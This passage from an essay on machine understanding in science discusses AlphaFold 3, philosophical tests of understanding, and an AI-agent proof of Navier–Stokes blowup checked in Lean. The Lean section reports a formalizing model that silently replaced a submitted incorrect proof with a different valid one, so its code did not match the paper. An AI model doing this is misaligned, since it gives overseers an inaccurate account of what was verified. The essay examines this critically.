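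In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) found that simple readouts of AlphaFold 3's internal numbers identified which amino acids touch, with accuracy growing from one stage of the network to the next. When they removed the alignments, the predictions' average similarity to the true structure fell from 0.94 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A few very distant relatives were enough to restore the network's internal order. These results are consistent with Roney and Ovchinnikov's view that related sequences point the network to the right region, but they also mean that AlphaFold 3 usually can't find that region from the sequence and physics alone.

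Newer programs add some of what was missing. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the Boltz programs can apply simple physical rules while building a structure, such as the rule that atoms repel each other at close range, although AlphaFold 3 still predicts protein structures better. Boltz-2 was also trained on 1.2 million measurements to estimate how strongly a ligand binds. Its estimates can therefore help users judge whether a ligand binds at all, which the models in the pocket tests could not predict directly.

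IsoDDE's best-known success concerns cereblon, a protein that marks others for destruction. For over 15 years, researchers assumed cereblon had a single pocket where drugs could act, until an experiment revealed a second, hidden one. Isomorphic Labs says IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone. If so, IsoDDE can find unfamiliar pockets, but the result doesn't show what it would predict for a familiar pocket that someone has destroyed.

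### Who understands when scientists use AlphaFold?

A biologist can use AlphaFold to find the probable shape of almost any human protein. Whether this means that the biologist, the program or the two together understand anything depends partly on what they are supposed to understand.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, describe three roles that a computer can play:

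- As a *computational microscope*, it shows people what they can't observe. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for instance, changed how biologists saw the sugars on its surface.
- As a *resource of inspiration*, it comes up with surprises that people then explain. A search for the form ammonia takes under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, where chemists had expected NH₃. They recognized a general process in this, and can now apply it without a computer.
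- As an *agent of understanding*, it would grasp a new idea itself and apply it elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues had found no example by 2022.

They propose a test for recognizing an agent of understanding. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't find a difference in quality between the teacher's explanations and the student's, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

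They introduce teaching as a *sufficient* sign of understanding, but then claim without argument that any machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, however far it is beyond what experts know. If the shape of a protein really depends on thousands of weak regularities, there may be no explanation short enough to teach, and a machine that knew those regularities would fail the test because they are too complicated. A defender can answer that such a machine has knowledge without understanding, but that makes the definition of understanding depend on human limits.

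Krenn and colleagues call AlphaFold an oracle that gives answers without understanding. They base this on a theory by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose typical consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. By this standard, biochemists understand a good deal about folding. They can say at once that a charged amino acid in the oily interior will probably make a protein less stable, though they can't predict the protein's shape. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape but often misses the effect of such a change. It therefore ranks below biochemists by de Regt and Dieks's standard, but above them if understanding is judged by accuracy on natural proteins.

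The philosopher Carl Hempel would have rejected this standard, because he regarded understanding as a subjective by-product of science that has no place in an account of what makes an explanation good. His view doesn't much help the case for AlphaFold, since he also thought that explanations derive events from laws, and AlphaFold provides none. A better reply is that intelligibility, as de Regt and Dieks define it, depends on who the scientists are and what skills they have. Biologists who use AlphaFold every day learn to expect unreliable predictions when a protein has few relatives or carries a mutation. This could make the program intelligible to them, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their understanding of proteins.

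A predicted structure can still help a biologist understand something other than folding. Seeing where an enzyme's pocket is, and which amino acids line it, helps a biologist explain how the enzyme works. For this purpose it makes little difference whether the structure came from an experiment or from AlphaFold, as long as it is right. Chomsky would say that prediction explains nothing about folding, and he could be right even if the biologist gains a real understanding of the enzyme.

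In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) worry that scientists will confuse prediction with understanding. They describe three illusions. Under the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists think they understand something better than they do, for instance because a model predicts it accurately. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test. Under the illusion of objectivity, they think an AI tool reflects no point of view, or every point of view, when it reflects a particular one that comes from its data and its makers.

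The reaction to CASP14 is an example of the first illusion. Its organizers announced that AlphaFold 2 had "solved" the protein-folding problem, but how a chain folds was still largely unexplained. Outeiral and colleagues complain that people often say "protein folding" when they mean structure prediction. The second illusion is also a risk, because a laboratory that relies on AlphaFold may neglect proteins with no fixed shape, which a single structure can't usefully describe.

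But Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that illusions of depth are not unique to AI, and that people gain a great deal by relying on what others know. No biologist understands every instrument in the laboratory. The experiments they cite on people who get answers from machines involved internet searches and students' tests, so they don't show how often working scientists are deceived. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. This score helps with natural proteins but is an unreliable warning for altered ones, which matter most here. Feldman and colleagues replaced a fifth of a protein's amino acids with damaging ones, and AlphaFold 3's average confidence was still just above the usual threshold for a good prediction.

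## The machine-written Navier–Stokes proof of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof, written by a system of AI agents, that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Unlike AlphaFold, which gives biologists an answer without an argument, this system supplied both. Mathematicians generally accept the theorem, but several who tried to read the proof said it had taught them very little.

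### When the speed of a fluid becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations, which people use to forecast the weather and design aircraft, apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any external force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

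A fluid's motion can concentrate into ever smaller and faster swirls, while viscosity spreads it out again. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalized sense. But nobody could show whether a smooth flow stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Proving any one of the four statements in the official description counts as a solution. According to statements A and B, a smooth flow without an outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). According to C and D, a smooth flow under a smooth force can blow up in those two settings.

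OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. In its main theorem, the fluid starts at rest, and for every viscosity some smooth force, confined to a limited region, makes the fluid's top speed grow without bound as time approaches 1, while the total energy stays finite. The energy can stay finite because it depends on the volume of moving fluid as well as its speed. If a swirl keeps its length while its width halves and its speed doubles, its volume falls to a quarter and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy stays the same.

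The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force normally blows up too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equation all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

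Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blowups from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. The remaining obstacle was that combining the layers could make the total force rough.

### How the agents found it

According to OpenAI, its staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try an unreleased model on all the open ones. They split agents running on this model into groups that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

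About 100 agents first solved an easier problem, a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI program to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* estimated from OpenAI's public prices that the tokens for Navier–Stokes cost 6 to 10 million dollars.

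At three-quarters of a word per token, 130 billion tokens come to nearly 100 billion words. A 166-page manuscript has perhaps 80,000 words, so the agents wrote about a million other words for each word in the paper.

### What a Lean check covers

A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

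Lean can't tell whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. If someone left out the condition that the force be smooth, the code would prove something far easier and Lean would still accept it. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask of such a proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists:

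- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

None of these establishes whether the code follows the argument in an accompanying paper. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's code does not follow the argument in its paper. An AI system turning a written proof into Lean revises the code until it compiles, and nothing in that procedure keeps the reasoning the same.

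To illustrate the problem, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code compiles even though the proof they submitted is wrong.

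In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma concerns an operation N⁻¹, which undoes a derivative in a particular direction. Let ‖F‖ₘ be the largest size reached by a function F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The paper and the code then contain different bounds:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The paper's argument splits F into waves of different frequencies k. Undoing the derivative multiplies a wave by at most about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by kᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave's original size is at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴, so its size after both operations is at most about 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k², which has a finite sum over all k. A fifth derivative makes the terms even smaller but isn't needed for the sum to be finite.

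This mismatch is harmless because the paper's bound follows from its own estimate for N, and the theorem doesn't depend on that bound, since the code compiles with the weaker one. A second mismatch is more substantial. To show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of their difference. The code also uses how steeply that difference varies, and derives its bound through a different chain of inequalities.

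Bastounis and colleagues say that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other proof, because the code verifies only the theorem. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so a patient reader can still compare one paper with one program, as Bastounis and colleagues did. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

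### Where the proof stands

Mathematicians' confidence in the theorem rests on the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the result was correct. Mathematicians have to read the written proof to gain confidence in it, and some have made progress. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrites the part that constructs the vortex and describes OpenAI's work as a major advance. A companion paper covers the small, rapidly oscillating pulses that cancel the remaining error.

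The theorem does not settle what a fluid does when no outside force acts on it. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming that a blowup can also happen in that case. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed the result and that a numerical certificate it depends on was still unpublished.

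Buckmaster and Alpöge are also in a dispute with OpenAI over the September proof. They had worked for about a year, with help from both companies' models, on blowups with a smooth force. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that he knew of nobody else pursuing this approach. He suspects that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about the work than the company admits. He also says that OpenAI pressed him to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

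OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ considerably. It acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first, but says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. In October, Information Age (2026) still described the matter as an allegation and a denial.

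The dispute matters to the question of understanding because a system shows less insight if it got the decisive idea from someone else. OpenAI's agents could have reached a forced blowup without a leak, since the staff assigned them all four versions of the problem and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their methods. These facts don't show where the final step, making the force smooth, came from.

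### What mathematicians learned from it

James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper was "not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into another. Buckmaster called it terribly written. He also criticised his own team's machine-written drafts, calling one "AI slop".

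On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, among them Maynard and Terence Tao, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), the statement calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes its warning that producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground". The signatories also object that hurried announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. Mathematicians had raised some of these concerns in June in the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration recommends how individuals, institutions and policymakers should respond to AI.

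Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as mathematical understanding have changed before. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many authors, too much for any one mathematician to absorb fully. He expects that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, and he doesn't see that as a defect.

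OpenAI said it published the result to help scientists and to inform the world about the pace of AI. On 21 September it announced an independent group of mathematicians to help review and communicate new results, but said the group would have no say in how fast OpenAI pursued them. Of the two aims, the medallists care about helping scientists, and OpenAI had so far done less for that than for the other. A result can show how capable a model is as soon as it appears, but mathematicians can use it only after someone has worked out the ideas.

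### Faster than anyone can read

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. Information Age reported that the company had already retracted three because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. OpenAI said that it had formalized 300 of the main results, which is about 80% if each problem has one main result. Melissa Lee, the mathematician who wrote the article, reported that a colleague read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

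Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that a model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind most of particle physics, is mathematically sound. This time OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists said they were satisfied that the roughly one million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem. They published the code but not the proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Outsiders can therefore know that the theorem holds without seeing any argument written for people.

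On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Lean specialists certified it the next day. Alpöge admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

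### The four-colour theorem and William Thurston

Mathematicians had an early version of this argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer checked that if a certain smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so can the original. The smaller map needs only four, so the original does too, which contradicts the assumption.

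No one could check the computer's part of the four-color theorem's proof by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof from beginning to end. To accept this one, they had to trust a machine, much as physicists trust an instrument, so he concluded that the theorem rested partly on experiment. Georges Gonthier later used a proof-checking program to verify the whole argument, which removed most of the remaining doubt about its correctness but made the proof no easier to survey.

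In a 1994 essay, the Fields medallist William Thurston interpreted the unease about Appel and Haken's proof as a desire to understand why the theorem is true, more than doubt about the proof's correctness. He wrote that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and he regarded proving theorems as only one way to do so.

In the four-colour proof, people devised the strategy and wrote the program, and they can explain in a paragraph why checking the cases is enough. They lack only the details, which are thousands of similar calculations. In OpenAI's paper, by contrast, a specialist can check each lemma and estimate, as the example with four derivatives shows, but readers couldn't see the strategy. Tymoczko's worry about surveying a proof therefore applies less to the 166-page paper than to 17 million lines of Lean, while Thurston's applies to both.

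### Who, if anyone, understands the proof?

Perhaps the system understands this mathematics better than any person does but writes badly. Thurston's career shows that the combination is possible. In the 1970s he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Nobody doubts that he understood foliations, but he came to think that people left partly because his papers gave results without the ways of thinking behind them. An AI system trained to produce correct proofs may likewise never learn what a reader needs.

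However, the claim that the system understood the proof but writes badly has to specify what understood it. The 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and perhaps no single agent had the whole proof in view. The group as a whole might have understood it, as the systems reply to Searle would allow, but then its bad writing is more than a small fault, because a group of people who understood a proof could usually say which three ideas made it work.

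The alternative is that the agents had competence without comprehension. Natural selection produced wings by discarding nearly every variation, and the agents discarded about a million words for each one in the paper. But quantity alone can't explain the result. There are far more possible 166-page manuscripts than possible chess games, and a blind search through 100 billion words would never reach one that makes sense. The agents must have been very good at recognizing which lines were worth pursuing. Whether that skill counts as comprehension depends on how it works internally, and nobody has published an analysis of this model like the ones researchers made of networks that do addition.

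Many of the complaints suggest instead that understanding belongs to a community, and that for this proof it doesn't exist yet. The medallists write that without mathematicians to develop them, AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive". This is plausible for mathematics as a shared body of knowledge but less convincing for an individual mind, since someone who finds a proof alone and dies before telling anyone still understood it. The medallists' claim is therefore compatible with either view of the machine, because it concerns whether the profession understands the proof, not whether the system that found it does.

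### Evidence that could decide

If the system grasped the ideas, it should be able to use them elsewhere. The agents did carry something over from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes, although OpenAI's staff told them to try. Other authors have started to build on the results. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), which concerns fluids in porous rock or soil, says its direct precedent is an Euler manuscript with the same result as OpenAI's. This shows that the proofs contain reusable ideas, but not that the system that wrote them could have picked those ideas out.

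Lei and Ren's version supports both sides of the dispute over machine understanding. They claim no original mathematical contribution, so the ideas must have been in the manuscript. But they had to introduce a new, simpler model to explain how the vortex's core works, and that explanation was evidently missing from the manuscript.

A simpler second proof would be a good sign of understanding if the machine found the simplification. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Much of this 200-fold reduction, which took five days, may have been tidying rather than insight, because Alpöge had admitted that his code was "full of garbage". Finding a new idea that makes whole chapters unnecessary would be much better evidence than deleting unused lines. The mathematician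 Michael Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has also written a 265-page account of the ideas, which is still incomplete.

Explanations are harder to judge, because models can explain a method they don't use. This problem is unusually easy to avoid in mathematics. An examiner could ask the system that found the proof which assumptions are essential, what would go wrong without each of them, and which altered versions of the theorem the same method would still prove, then use Lean to check many of the answers. Someone who understands the lemma about N⁻¹ knows that a fifth derivative makes no difference, since the functions are smooth and so have derivatives of every order. A more interesting question is whether the force could be analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) investigates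 this for flows that share key properties of OpenAI's vortex. If the system could predict such findings before anyone proved them, it would be hard to argue that it only writes proofs that happen to be right. It would also come close to passing the teaching test that Krenn and colleagues proposed for scientific understanding.

These results do not require 10,000 agents. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's reporting. This makes it harder to attribute the model's success to massive searches directed by people, although one prompt can still start a lot of computation.

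### Is this still pattern-based?

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't describe how it trained the model. Developers commonly train such models first on text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This second stage still produces patterns spread across the network's weights, but they come from the model's own attempts as well as from human writing. AlphaZero similarly learned from its own games.

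The system uses learned patterns to search for a proof, and Lean checks the proof by applying a few explicit rules. Lean doesn't rely on what has usually worked, so it is almost the opposite of a statistical learner. "Pattern-based" therefore describes how the system finds a promising step, not what makes the finished theorem trustworthy. One could object that mathematicians also guess from experience which approach might work and then check it by logic, and nobody concludes that they don't understand mathematics.

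How much credit the learned part deserves depends on when the checking happened. If the agents had submitted millions of attempts to Lean and kept the one that passed, much of the credit would belong to Lean. OpenAI reports that the agents had their proof before the 17 hours of formalization began, although they could run code and may have used Lean while finding it. GPT-6 Astra then turned the proof into one that compiles, replacing some of its arguments. So the learned part seems to have produced an argument in ordinary mathematical language that was at least close to correct.

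Errors still do much less harm when a checker can catch them. KataGo misjudged a ring of stones, and nothing exposed the mistake until it lost them. AlphaFold 3 had no check to catch a ligand placed in a destroyed pocket that it no longer fits. In mathematics, Lean rejects a bad step however plausible it looks. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent, so a model that guesses equally well there could be wrong without anyone noticing.
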